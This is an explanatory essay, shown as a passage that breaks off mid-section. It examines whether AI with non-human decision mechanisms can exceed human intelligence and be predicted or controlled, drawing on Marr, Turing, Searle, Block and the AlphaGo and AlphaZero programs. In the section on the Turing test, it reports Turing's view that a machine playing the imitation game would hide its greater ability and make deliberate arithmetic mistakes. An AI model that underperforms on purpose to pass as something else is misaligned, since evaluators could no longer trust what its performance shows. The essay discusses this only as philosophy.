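# AI that works unlike the human mind: whether it can exceed human intelligence, and whether its decisions can be predicted and controlled

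## What it means for a machine to use a method unlike human thought

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things for which people need intelligence, such as playing chess, recognising a face or proving a theorem. Researchers can pursue this aim without copying the way people do these things. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, defined AI in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". He added that this work is related to using computers to understand human intelligence, but that "AI does not have to confine itself to methods that are biologically observable".

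Half a century earlier, researchers had described the aim differently. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) was based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be ...".

"Simulate" can mean reproducing a process's behaviour or reproducing the inner steps that lead to it, and the proposal does not specify which. It uses the verb for a calculator that does another machine's job, which concerns behaviour, and in the next sentence for the higher functions of the brain, which could be either. Its listed goals (using language, forming abstractions, solving problems then reserved for humans, and self-improvement) do not specify a method. The two texts are therefore probably closer than they look. In any case, by 2007 McCarthy's answer to whether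 AI is about simulating human intelligence was "Sometimes but not always or even usually". He explained that most researchers study the problems the world presents, and may use methods that nobody has observed in people or that take far more computing than a person can do.

### One sum, two procedures

Whether a machine's method is unlike ours depends on what counts as the method. The usual vocabulary for this comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision. Marr (1982) held that fully understanding any information-processing device takes three descriptions: what it computes and why, what representation and procedure (algorithm) it uses, and what physical medium it runs in. His example was a supermarket cash register, which adds because addition fits the rules of shopping. Buying nothing should cost nothing, returning an item should cancel its price, and the bill should not change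 if the goods are rung up in a different order or paid for in two piles. These conditions single out addition, whatever numerals or wiring the register uses.

Now let a child and a pocket calculator both add 36 and 59.

| Level of description | Child, adding in the head | Pocket calculator |
|---|---|---|
| What is computed | The sum, 95 | The sum, 95 |
| By what procedure | 30 + 50 = 80; 6 + 9 = 15; 80 + 15 = 95 | 6 + 9 = 15, keep 5 and carry 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9; so 95 |
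| In what medium | Nerve cells | Transistors |

The child's column shows one of several methods. *Improving mental arithmetic ability of primary school students with schema teaching method* describes pupils who split both numbers into tens and units, as in that column, and others who split only the second number, adding 36 + 50 = 86 and then 86 + 9. That last step crosses a ten, and according to *Decade effects in mental addition*, people frequently break such a step in two, which would give 86 + 4 = 90 and 90 + 5 = 95. Other children work from right to left and carry, and Marr pointed out that they may be using the same algorithm as a cash register, only in a different medium. He also noted that pocket calculators mostly work directly in decimal, while general-purpose computers convert to binary (36 becomes 100100, 59 becomes 111011), add, and convert back.

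Whether the machine's method differs from the child's depends on which child and which machine. The medium differs in every case, so that difference alone cannot show that the methods differ. A *decision mechanism* is the set of steps inside a person or machine that turn an input into a choice, not the choice itself. It belongs to Marr's middle level. A mechanism is *unlike human cognition* if its representations or procedure differ from those people use for the same task. People who give the medium more weight are often thinking about consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, splits Marr's physical level into three: a system's causal structure, the functions of an organism, and the organism's coupling to its surroundings. One can compare how two players choose a chess move without deciding whether any of these matters for consciousness.

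The physical medium does have a small influence on which procedures work well. By Marr's figure, a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, because biological wiring takes few resources, whereas a conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates. Procedures that do many things at once therefore suit a brain better than a conventional chip.

However, the task itself tends to lead people and machines to the same methods. McCarthy (1971), in *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Intelligence*, gave the example of a shortcut in games. Suppose a player has found a move that gains something and is now examining a second move. Once the player finds one reply that would make the second move gain less than the first, the player can reject that move without examining the other replies. McCarthy argued that good play requires this shortcut or an equivalent,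 "whether the player be man, machine, or Martian". If he was right, a machine designed without regard to how people think will still share some of their methods.

Comparing a machine's method with human thought is also difficult because nobody fully understands how human thought works. Psychologists have long taken certain regularities in human thought and language as evidence that the mind applies explicit rules to symbols. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that this evidence is weaker now that artificial neural networks show similar regularities. A system can produce nearly the same results as a set of rules while working quite differently inside. Similar behaviour is therefore little evidence that a machine and a person follow the same steps.

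Errors are better evidence of which method was used. Marr wrote that "different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways" when an experimenter pushes them to their limits or withholds information they need. A child who forgets to carry gets 85 for the sum above, while one who rounds 59 up to 60 and forgets to subtract the extra 1 gets 96.

### Different, better, out of control

Someone who says that an AI system "doesn't think like us" may mean that its mechanism differs from ours, that it outperforms us, or that we cannot predict or control it. These are separate claims, though people often treat one as implying the others. A pocket calculator, for example, works differently from a human mind and outperforms us at arithmetic, yet we can predict and control it.

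The calculator uses a different procedure from the child's column method, and it does long multiplication faster and more accurately than any person. Its owner can still predict that it will display the product, and anyone with paper and patience can work out what that number is. It is also easy to control, because it computes only after someone presses its keys and the result goes no further than the display. All this is possible because people settled every level of the device in advance, by choosing the function, writing the procedure and designing the circuit.

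Even so, the prediction has limits. McCarthy (1988), in *AI as CS and the scientific epistemology of the common sense world*, described the flip-flop, a small circuit with two signal inputs and a clock. The manufacturer specifies what happens if exactly one of the two inputs stays high while the clock is on. The specification doesn't cover what happens if both are high or both are low, and two flip-flops from the same factory may then behave differently. Engineers avoid this problem by keeping the circuit within its "design rules". A guarantee of this kind depends on someone keeping the device within the specified conditions.

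### One task, many tasks, nearly all tasks

A claim that a machine outperforms people needs to name the task. In 1971 McCarthy reported that a program played kalah, a simple board game, better than any human. He added that a program could easily beat every rat and every person at running mazes, but nobody would think it especially intelligent, because it would contain so few of the mechanisms that intelligence involves. *Superhuman* means better than the best people at a stated task, and does not imply that the machine will do well at any other.

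It is easy to forget that a machine's skill at one task need not indicate skill at others, because among people it often does. McCarthy observed in 2007 that a child who can repeat a long string of digits tends to do well at other mental tasks, but that even a very limited computer can repeat digits easily. He also described MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood. It did better than medical students and practising doctors, provided its users respected its limits, which were severe. MYCIN represented bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not patients, death or the passage of time.

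To claim that a machine beats people at nearly all tasks, one needs a way to count and weigh every possible task. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes one. It condenses definitions of intelligence from psychologists and others into a single sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts and receives signals back, including a reward that indicates how good its situation is. Its score is a weighted sum of the total reward it can expect in each environment that a computer could in principle describe, with the total in each capped at 1. Simpler environments count for more, and each extra bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves its weight.

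Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, does very badly on this measure. It earns a high reward in chess, which has little weight because it is complicated, and almost none in other environments. Legg and Hutter ranked it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards after which observations, because that program earns some reward in many environments. They remarked that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

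Legg and Hutter's definition puts no limits on an agent's internal workings. They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, but it could equally be the effect of capacities that humans lack. An unfamiliar mechanism therefore doesn't lower a machine's score. Whether this sort of success amounts to real thinking is a separate dispute, on which Alan Turing and John Searle gave opposite answers. The definition has a serious drawback, which is that nobody can compute the score, because no procedure can compute the length of the shortest program in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) concedes that the definition is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviewed six families of definition and still found none that researchers widely accept. Anyone who claims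 today that AI exceeds human intelligence in every respect is therefore relying on a choice of tests and on a judgement that those tests represent all the others.

### Procedures that nobody wrote

Programmers wrote Deep Blue's search procedure. Most of the systems that now provoke this argument acquired their procedures in another way, by training.

A *neural network* is a large collection of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of that connection, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. The numbers the units produce as the network processes an input are its *activations*, which change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Training consists of repeatedly running the network on examples, scoring its output, and adjusting the weights slightly to improve the score.

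In *training by imitation*, the score measures how closely a network's output matches something a person did, such as the move a strong player made, the label someone gave a photograph, or the next word in a text. A *language model* is a network trained this way to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. It writes by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. Imitation pushes the network's output towards human output, but it puts no comparable pressure on the steps that produce the output.

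*Reinforcement learning* does not use human examples. The system tries actions, and those that bring reward become more likely. Legg and Hutter illustrated the loop of action, observation and reward with a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, another guess may pay better, and a player that learns from its winnings can discover this without being told. Because the reward measures only how well the player did, and not how closely it played like a person, both the system's steps and its resulting choices can differ from human practice. Developers of language models commonly train them by imitation first, then by reinforcement learning.

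A *chain of thought* is the working that a language model writes out before it answers or acts. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which models chose between gambles. With written reasoning, the models almost always took the gamble with the highest expected value. Without it, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities entirely. The written reasoning can therefore be part of how a model decides, but it need not be the whole process, since the text does not show the activations behind each word.

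The calculator's designers knew all three of Marr's levels because they had chosen them. The makers of a language model do not know the middle level, its representations and procedures, because the network learned these in training. As Ku and colleagues put it, computer scientists "have created systems that they do not understand". The makers do know the training objective exactly, and that alone supports some predictions. R. Thomas McCoy and others reasoned that a system trained to predict text would do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where this should make no difference. They tested GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, on counting the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. On decoding a simple cipher, it scored 51 per cent when the hidden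 message was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words.

GPT-4 is long out of date as a measure of what language models can do, but the result still separates the three claims in a way the calculator does not. Someone counting one letter at a time would not fail at 29 and succeed at 30, so the model was almost certainly not counting in the ordinary way. It also did worse than a careful person, and an ordinary user would have been unlikely to predict the failure. McCoy and his colleagues predicted it without examining the network's internals, by reasoning from what the model had been trained to do.

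Other GPT-4 errors look more human. When asked for the probabilities of an event and its opposite, it gave figures that did not add up to one, and across many such questions its deviations followed much the same pattern as people's. By Marr's test, this similarity is evidence of a shared procedure, but the evidence is weak because a network trained on what people write could learn the pattern of their judgements without learning the steps that produce it.

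Knowing a network's training objective also helps less with prediction than knowing the function a machine computes. If we know that a calculator does addition, we can work out what it should show even for two numbers that nobody has added before. Knowing that a network was trained to predict the next token tells us what earned a good score in training, but not what the network will do in situations its training did not contain. Researchers call behaviour in such situations *generalisation*, and they have to discover it by testing.

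## The argument that AI only simulates human intelligence

People who say that AI "only simulates" intelligence may mean that it behaves as if it understood but does not actually understand. They may instead mean that it cannot outperform humans, because a copy cannot do better than its original. The best-known philosophical arguments concern the first claim, although people often cite them to support the second.

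### Imitating behaviour and imitating steps

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to work out which is which. The machine has to simulate human behaviour, but it can use any internal process to do so. Turing also allowed for machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked because they had used a largely experimental method, which is a fair description of trained neural networks.

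Turing saw that the imitation game puts machines at a disadvantage. A person who pretended to be a machine would fail, because slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. A machine might likewise fail to pass for a person while doing something that deserves to be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection very strong, but he set it aside because a machine that played the game well would have passed despite the disadvantage.

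That answer covers only machines that pass the Turing test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* points out that passing can qualify a machine as intelligent but isn't required for intelligence, since a machine at least as clever as we are might still be unable to mimic us. A machine that outdoes people would have to hide its greater ability to pass. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player waits about thirty seconds and then gives the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 as 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing may or may not have intended that error, but he wrote later in his paper that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

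Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two other founders of AI, wanted to simulate the inner steps of human thinking. With J. C. Shaw they had written the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of the first 51 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical basis of mathematics. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If the operation doesn't yet fit the situation, making it fit becomes a new goal. Newell and Simon's everyday example was a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car needs a new battery, so getting one becomes the parent's next goal.

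To check the program, they asked people to think aloud while solving logic problems, and compared the transcripts with the program's record of its steps. The two matched well in some places and poorly in others. In a simulation of this kind, a right answer counts as a failure if the program reaches it by steps that people do not take, though the same answer would count as a success in Turing's game.

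### The Chinese Room

Newell and Simon held that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as human beings. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued against this view, which he called strong AI. It holds that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other mental states. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man finds his hamburger burnt and storms out of the restaurant without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story doesn't say so.

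Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. He does not know that the people outside are passing in questions and treating the symbols he returns as answers, which are as good as a native speaker's. He still does not understand Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either.

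In a later chapter, *Can Computers Think?*, Searle set out the reasoning in four premises:

1. Brains cause minds.
2. Syntax (the form and arrangement of symbols) is not sufficient for semantics (what they mean).
3. A computer program consists entirely of its formal, syntactical structure.
4. Minds have semantic contents, since thoughts are about things.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 yield the main conclusion, that no program by itself is enough to give a system a mind. Adding premise 1 implies that brains do not cause minds solely by running a program. Premise 1 also implies that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's, so an artefact with a mind would need those powers and not just a program. Searle allowed that something other than a brain might have them. Martians with green slime in their heads, for example, might think if the slime had the right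 powers.

Searle said explicitly that his argument does not depend on machines working on different principles from people. In one reply he considered, a program simulates every nerve-cell firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered that a man could reproduce the same pattern of firings by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In Marr's terms, Searle held that even a perfect match of procedure would not be enough, because the physical medium must have the right causal powers. The Chinese Room therefore cannot help decide whether a machine's mechanism resembles ours, since Searle's verdict is the same either way.

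John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm does not make anyone wet, and he saw no more reason to think that a simulation of understanding understands anything.

The most common response, the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a system that includes the rule book and his scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy called the man Mr Hyde and the process he carries out Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but Jekyll might, if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. In his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), McCarthy compared the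 man to a computer running an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions of another program. An interpreter can run a chess program without containing anything about chess.

Searle thought the systems reply begged the question, because the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and the two sides disagree about whether right answers are enough. His complaint is fair, but neither side has a proof. Searle's own reply assumes that a process carried out in a man's head can't understand anything the man doesn't, which McCarthy denies.

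Another response is that some simulations are the real thing. Turing explained that a digital computer with enough storage can mimic any machine that moves between separate, definite states. An adding machine is one example, and a computer that simulates it produces a real sum. Similarly, a program that simulates a chess player can really checkmate its opponent. A simulated storm gets no one wet because wetness is a physical effect, which calculation cannot produce. The dispute is therefore over whether calculation can produce understanding, as it can produce a sum. Searle thinks it cannot, and that even the computer's arithmetic is less than it seems, because a computer that prints "4" does not know that the symbol means four.

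Searle's argument does not limit what a machine can do. He granted from the start that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's. He said his desk adding machine had calculating capacities but no *intentionality*, the property of being about something. In the later chapter he expected computers to get much better at simulating human behaviour, but said this would not affect his argument. A room that answered questions no Chinese speaker could answer would not affect it either.

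### Block's table of conversations

Turing briefly considered a machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet. He thought this was a poor objection to his test because questioning would expose the machine. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine of this kind that questioning could not expose.

If the test lasts an hour, only a finite number of typed conversations can fit into it. Block imagined that programmers had listed every one in which the machine's side is sensible. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a conversation on the list that opens with exactly that message and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth, and it continues this way until the hour is up. The machine would pass, but Block credited it with about as much intelligence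 as a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who compiled the list. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Block allowed that a being could process information quite differently from us and still be intelligent. He considered this machine unintelligent because of the particular way it differs from us, which is that it does not work anything out.

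A machine that finds all its replies in a stored list is possible only in principle. A hundred-character message typed on a keyboard with thirty keys can take about 10¹⁴⁸ forms, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those messages are gibberish, but a list that covered an hour of sensible conversation would still be far too big to build. So a real system that does well on a wide range of questions that nobody could have listed in advance must be computing its answers in some way, though many mechanisms could do this.

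### Looking backward, and the case of flight

Many present-day sceptics go further than Searle and claim that there are things AI cannot achieve. Turing had already listed things that people said a machine would never do, including "do something really new", and he suspected that people had simply generalised from the limited machines they had seen. Felin and Holweg defend the claim in *Theory Is All You Need*, a 2024 paper on decision making. They describe AI as "largely backward-looking and imitative" because it makes predictions from past data. In their account, people form theories about what causes what, and use them to intervene in the world and generate new data.

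They begin by comparing how much language a model and a child take in. They estimate that the training text of a large model of early 2024 contained about 13 trillion tokens, which would take a person over 164,000 years to read. A child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years, yet produces sentences unlike any it has heard. They argue that the model learns which words tend to occur together and uses this to reword what people have already said. They imagine a model trained in 1633 on everything written up to then. It would reject Galileo's view that the earth goes round the sun, because most of the books put the earth at the centre and the model has no guide to truth except how often a claim occurs.

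Felin and Holweg's longest example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that no bird above fifty pounds can fly and that a flying machine was therefore impossible. The astronomer Simon Newcomb and the physicist Lord Kelvin were as pessimistic. Otto Lilienthal died attempting to fly in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. Anyone who held beliefs in proportion to this evidence would have given up. The Wrights instead asked why earlier attempts had failed, and divided the task into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. To study lift, they built a wind tunnel, tested many wing shapes, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high. Felin and Holweg call this a *data-belief asymmetry*, because the Wrights believed they could fly before the data supported it, and that belief led them to run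 the experiments that produced the data.

The example does not separate people from machines as clearly as Felin and Holweg need it to, because LeConte, Newcomb and Kelvin also had human minds and were wrong. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose the case with hindsight, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is ahead of its time or a delusion. The Galileo comparison is also uneven, because Galileo had a telescope and the imagined model has only books. A system that can run experiments, and is rewarded in training for what works, need not side with the majority of its sources. Whether any system can do this well enough to discover something important has to be tested, because the way language models learn from text does not settle it.

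In a footnote, Felin and Holweg limit their claim to past and current AI. This was wise, because one test they relied on no longer supports them. To support their view that language models only repeat memorised answers, they cited the abstraction and reasoning corpus, a set of puzzles that François Chollet designed in 2019 to be new to whoever attempts them. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5 per cent on the first version of the test. Felin and Holweg can still reply that finding the right problem, as the Wrights did, takes more intelligence than solving one that somebody else has set.

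### Reading too much into models, and too little

Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft, objects to how people attribute human traits to language models. According to IBM (2026), he reviewed hundreds of computer science papers over two years and found that 57 per cent assumed such traits before any experiment began. Of the papers that set out to study the traits, 77 per cent concluded that the models have them. To illustrate his objection in his own paper, *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, he used the strategy game's map editor to build logic gates, the elementary switches of computing, in which a goat on grass is a 0 and a goat on a bridge is a 1. He wired the gates into a neural network and described it in the language of AI research, which made the goats sound "agentic" and seem to cooperate.

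The demonstration shows how easily such words can be made to fit, but it shows less about what models can do. Single nerve cells also look unimpressive, and Turing's reasoning about universal machines implies that enough goats could run any computer program, including a language model, and produce the same output, though far too slowly to be useful. The goats, like Searle's water pipes, therefore do not show a limit on performance. The figure of 77 per cent does not prove bias by itself, since it would also be high if the traits were real. Comparing papers that assumed the traits with papers that did not would be a better test.

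Still, the habit de Wynter objects to is probably widespread. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it linguistic pareidolia, in which people perceive a human-like mind in text that looks like the product of human thought, much as they see faces in clouds. They may do this even when they know the text comes from a computer.

A system trained on a simple objective can still develop complicated abilities. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) discuss two claims used to dismiss language models, that a model is "just a next-token predictor" and that it is "just a machine". They point out that, by the reasoning of the first claim, people are "just next-child producers", since evolution favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more descendants. The human mind is complicated even though that objective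 is simple. Similarly, a model might predict a text better if it represented what the writer was trying to achieve. Hussain and colleagues add that it is often untrue that a model has only learned to predict the next token, because that training is now usually followed by reinforcement learning.

On the claim that AI is "just a machine", they accept that people are too ready to see thought in machines. But they also describe the opposite bias of regarding thought as so special that only humans could have it.

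Their analogy with evolution shows only that one inference is bad, and they make no positive case that language models think. They exempt Searle's argument from their criticism because Searle specifies what is missing. Felin and Holweg also specify what is missing, namely causal theories and the experiments that follow from them. But they infer that a model trained to predict words can only restate what it has read, and the analogy undermines that inference.

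Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Minds*, compare people and AI systems across 363 articles and conclude that both rely more on statistical processing, association and approximation than on strict logic. Both are prone to biases and distorted memories, and it is hard to see how either reaches a decision. They think sceptics compare machines with an idealised human who reasons from deep understanding. They accept that people and AI systems differ in embodiment, intentionality and conscious experience.

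There are reasons to discount this conclusion somewhat. Tremblay and colleagues say they aim to support the case that human and artificial cognition are "very much alike", and a narrative review gives its writers considerable freedom over what to emphasise. They also treat people and machines as information processors from the start, which is close to the practice de Wynter criticises. And "statistical processing" is so broad a term that two different procedures can both fit it, just as a child's method of adding and a pocket calculator's both count as "arithmetic". *LLMorphism* (2026) warns of a related error in the other direction, in which people who have grown used to language models begin to think their own minds work the same way.

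### What the arguments predict

Only some of these positions have consequences for how well a system will perform.

| Position | What it implies about performance | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| General Problem Solver, as a copy of human steps | The program succeeds and fails where people do | Success or failure by steps that people do not take |
| Searle's Chinese Room | Nothing | No test score could |
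| A machine like Block's | Its replies are only as good as those its programmers stored | Good answers to questions that nobody could have listed |
| Felin and Holweg | AI restates what people know and finds nothing new, except by fluke | Repeated discoveries that go beyond the training data and survive checking |
| De Wynter | Nothing about scores, but human traits will be a poor guide to behaviour | Cases where such a trait correctly predicts behaviour in new situations |
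| Hussain and colleagues | A simple training objective does not by itself limit ability | An ability that such training never produces, at any scale |
| Tremblay and colleagues | AI shares many human biases and limitations | Strengths and errors with no human counterpart |

To refute Felin and Holweg, AI would have to produce new knowledge more than once, because they allow for flukes. Superhuman performance alone would not be enough, since they grant in their opening pages that machines beat people at chess. To test the claim that machines and people share mechanisms, it is better to compare the mistakes each makes, as Marr recommended.

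## Go and chess programs: stronger than any player, with weaknesses no player has

Board games are useful for comparing how people and machines decide, because players record every move and the winner is clear. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and no computer can follow every line of play to the end.

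A program can search fewer positions if it examines only promising moves and stops each line of play early to estimate who is ahead. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, does both, using a separate neural network for each.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

The *policy network* proposes moves by giving every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict what a strong player did next. On positions kept out of its training, the move it rated most probable matched the human's 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier program. The network therefore simulates how strong players behave, but DeepMind did not design it to reproduce the steps in their thinking.

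The *value network* estimates who is winning. To train it, DeepMind first had a copy of the policy network play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward only for winning, until the copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games. This stronger player then played 30 million games against itself. DeepMind took one position from each game and trained the value network to predict the winner from that position alone. When DeepMind had earlier used complete human games, the network memorised the games instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result.

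AlphaGo combines the two networks in a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of moves and replies through many trial lines of play. Each trial starts from the position on the board and follows moves that earlier trials have examined. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, AlphaGo takes the value network's estimate, finishes the game quickly with a much cruder move-picker, and averages the two results. It then includes this figure in the running average for every move along the path.

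At each step of a trial, AlphaGo picks the move for which this total is highest:

Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the trials that have gone through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and N is the number of those trials. P is the policy network's probability for the move. T is the total number of trials through all the moves in the position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Everything after the first plus sign is a bonus. It is large for moves that people often play and shrinks as more trials go through the move, so in the long run the program chooses by average result.

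The following numbers are invented to illustrate the rule, with c set to 1 and 100 visits so far.

| Move | P | Visits (N) | Average result (Q) | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the usual move | 0.60 | 74 | 0.10 | 0.60 × 10 / 75 = 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B, a common alternative | 0.30 | 24 | 0.05 | 0.30 × 10 / 25 = 0.12 | 0.17 |
| C, which people rarely play | 0.03 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.03 × 10 / 3 = 0.10 | 0.25 |

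The search tries C next because its first two trials went well. If every further trial of C also scores 0.15, the search tries C seven times in a row before A's total passes C's. But if the next trial reveals a strong reply and scores −0.45, C's average drops to −0.05 and its total to about 0.03, and the search returns to A. When its time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because one lucky trial can distort an average more easily than a count.

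Conventional chess programs use McCarthy's shortcut and stop examining a move as soon as they find one good enough reply to it, but this strict rule had not worked well in Go. AlphaGo gets a similar effect gradually, by searching a move less as its results get worse.

AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap.

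In that match AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, and Silver and colleagues suggested that its approach was "perhaps closer to how humans play". The approach does resemble human play in outline, since a strong player also notices a few likely moves, reads ahead and judges the outcome. But the detailed procedure is unlike human thought, because no person keeps running averages over thousands of trial games.

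DeepMind's AlphaGo played better when a network that imitated human players proposed its moves than when the stronger, self-trained network did. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people pick out a varied set of promising moves, whereas a network trained to win concentrates on the single move it rates best.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game it placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth line. Teachers usually advise against this because it lets the opponent build solid territory along the edge. A Go player quoted by Google Arts & Culture said that no experienced human would have played there, and that AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance of a person choosing the move.

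Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a game-by-game account, records that several of AlphaGo's moves that day surprised the expert commentators. Both sides used up their two hours and went into overtime before Lee resigned. AlphaGo won the match four games to one.

If the version that played Lee worked like the published one, the figure of one in ten thousand is P in the selection rule, the output of the network that imitates people. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that the move must have had a very high average result to make up for so small a probability. In the setting of the example above, an untried move with P at 0.0001 would have a bonus of only 0.1 after a million trials. The real program had a different constant, but the search must still miss some good moves under this rule, because a move that people never play may never get its first trial. Bailey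 also points out that the search is partly random, so it is unclear whether the same program would have played move 37 again.

Move 37 is evidence against the view that AI only simulates people. AlphaGo contained a good simulation of human play, which gave the move a very low probability, but the rest of the program led it to play the move anyway. The win does not prove that the move was good, since AlphaGo was probably the stronger player and might have won without it.

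A spectator who had seen the first game could sensibly have bet on AlphaGo to win the second, but would have had almost no chance of naming that move. Past results are enough to judge a player's strength, but finding the move would have required playing about as well as AlphaGo. Even betting on AlphaGo to win was not safe, because Lee won the fourth game. It was easier for AlphaGo to predict a human player's moves. In an informal game, its search predicted a reply from Fan Hui, who played something else but said afterwards that he preferred the predicted move.

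### AlphaZero, which had no human games

AlphaGo first learned from human games. DeepMind gave its successor, AlphaZero, only the rules and a network with random weights, and had it learn by playing against itself. A single network produces both the move probabilities and an estimate of who is winning. Training adjusts the probabilities towards the moves that the tree search selected, and the estimate towards the game's actual result. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds better moves than the network would choose on its own, so the network has slightly better play to imitate even as it improves.

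*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports a 100-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It searched about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish searched about 70 million. AlphaZero also beat leading programs at Go and at shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, using the same method.

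To some extent, these figures show a victory of judgement over brute force. But they exaggerate AlphaZero's advantage, because although it looks at far fewer positions, running a neural network on each one takes several orders of magnitude more computation than the formulas in a conventional program.

*Learning to Play* (2026) notes that all earlier strong programs for chess and shogi relied on a search with evaluation rules written specifically for each game. AlphaZero replaced these rules with one general learning method, but the resulting networks are not general. A network trained on chess cannot play Go well, so DeepMind trained AlphaZero separately for each of the three games at which it is superhuman.

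Felin and Holweg's description of AI as backward-looking doesn't fit AlphaZero, which had no human games to learn from and produced its own data by trying things out, as they say people do. Still, in a game the outcome of every experiment is unusually easy to determine with certainty, an advantage the Wright brothers did not have.

### Human concepts in a self-taught program

A program that has never seen a human game might have none of our ideas about chess. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested this in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). They took positions from 100,000 human games and computed the values of many concepts for each position. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and others were scores that Stockfish computes, such as king safety.

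McGrath and colleagues then fitted *probes*. A probe is a weighted sum of the activations in one layer of the network, fitted to predict one concept. If it succeeds on positions not used to fit it, the layer holds that information in an easily readable form. The researchers repeated this for every layer and at many stages of training, up to a million steps.

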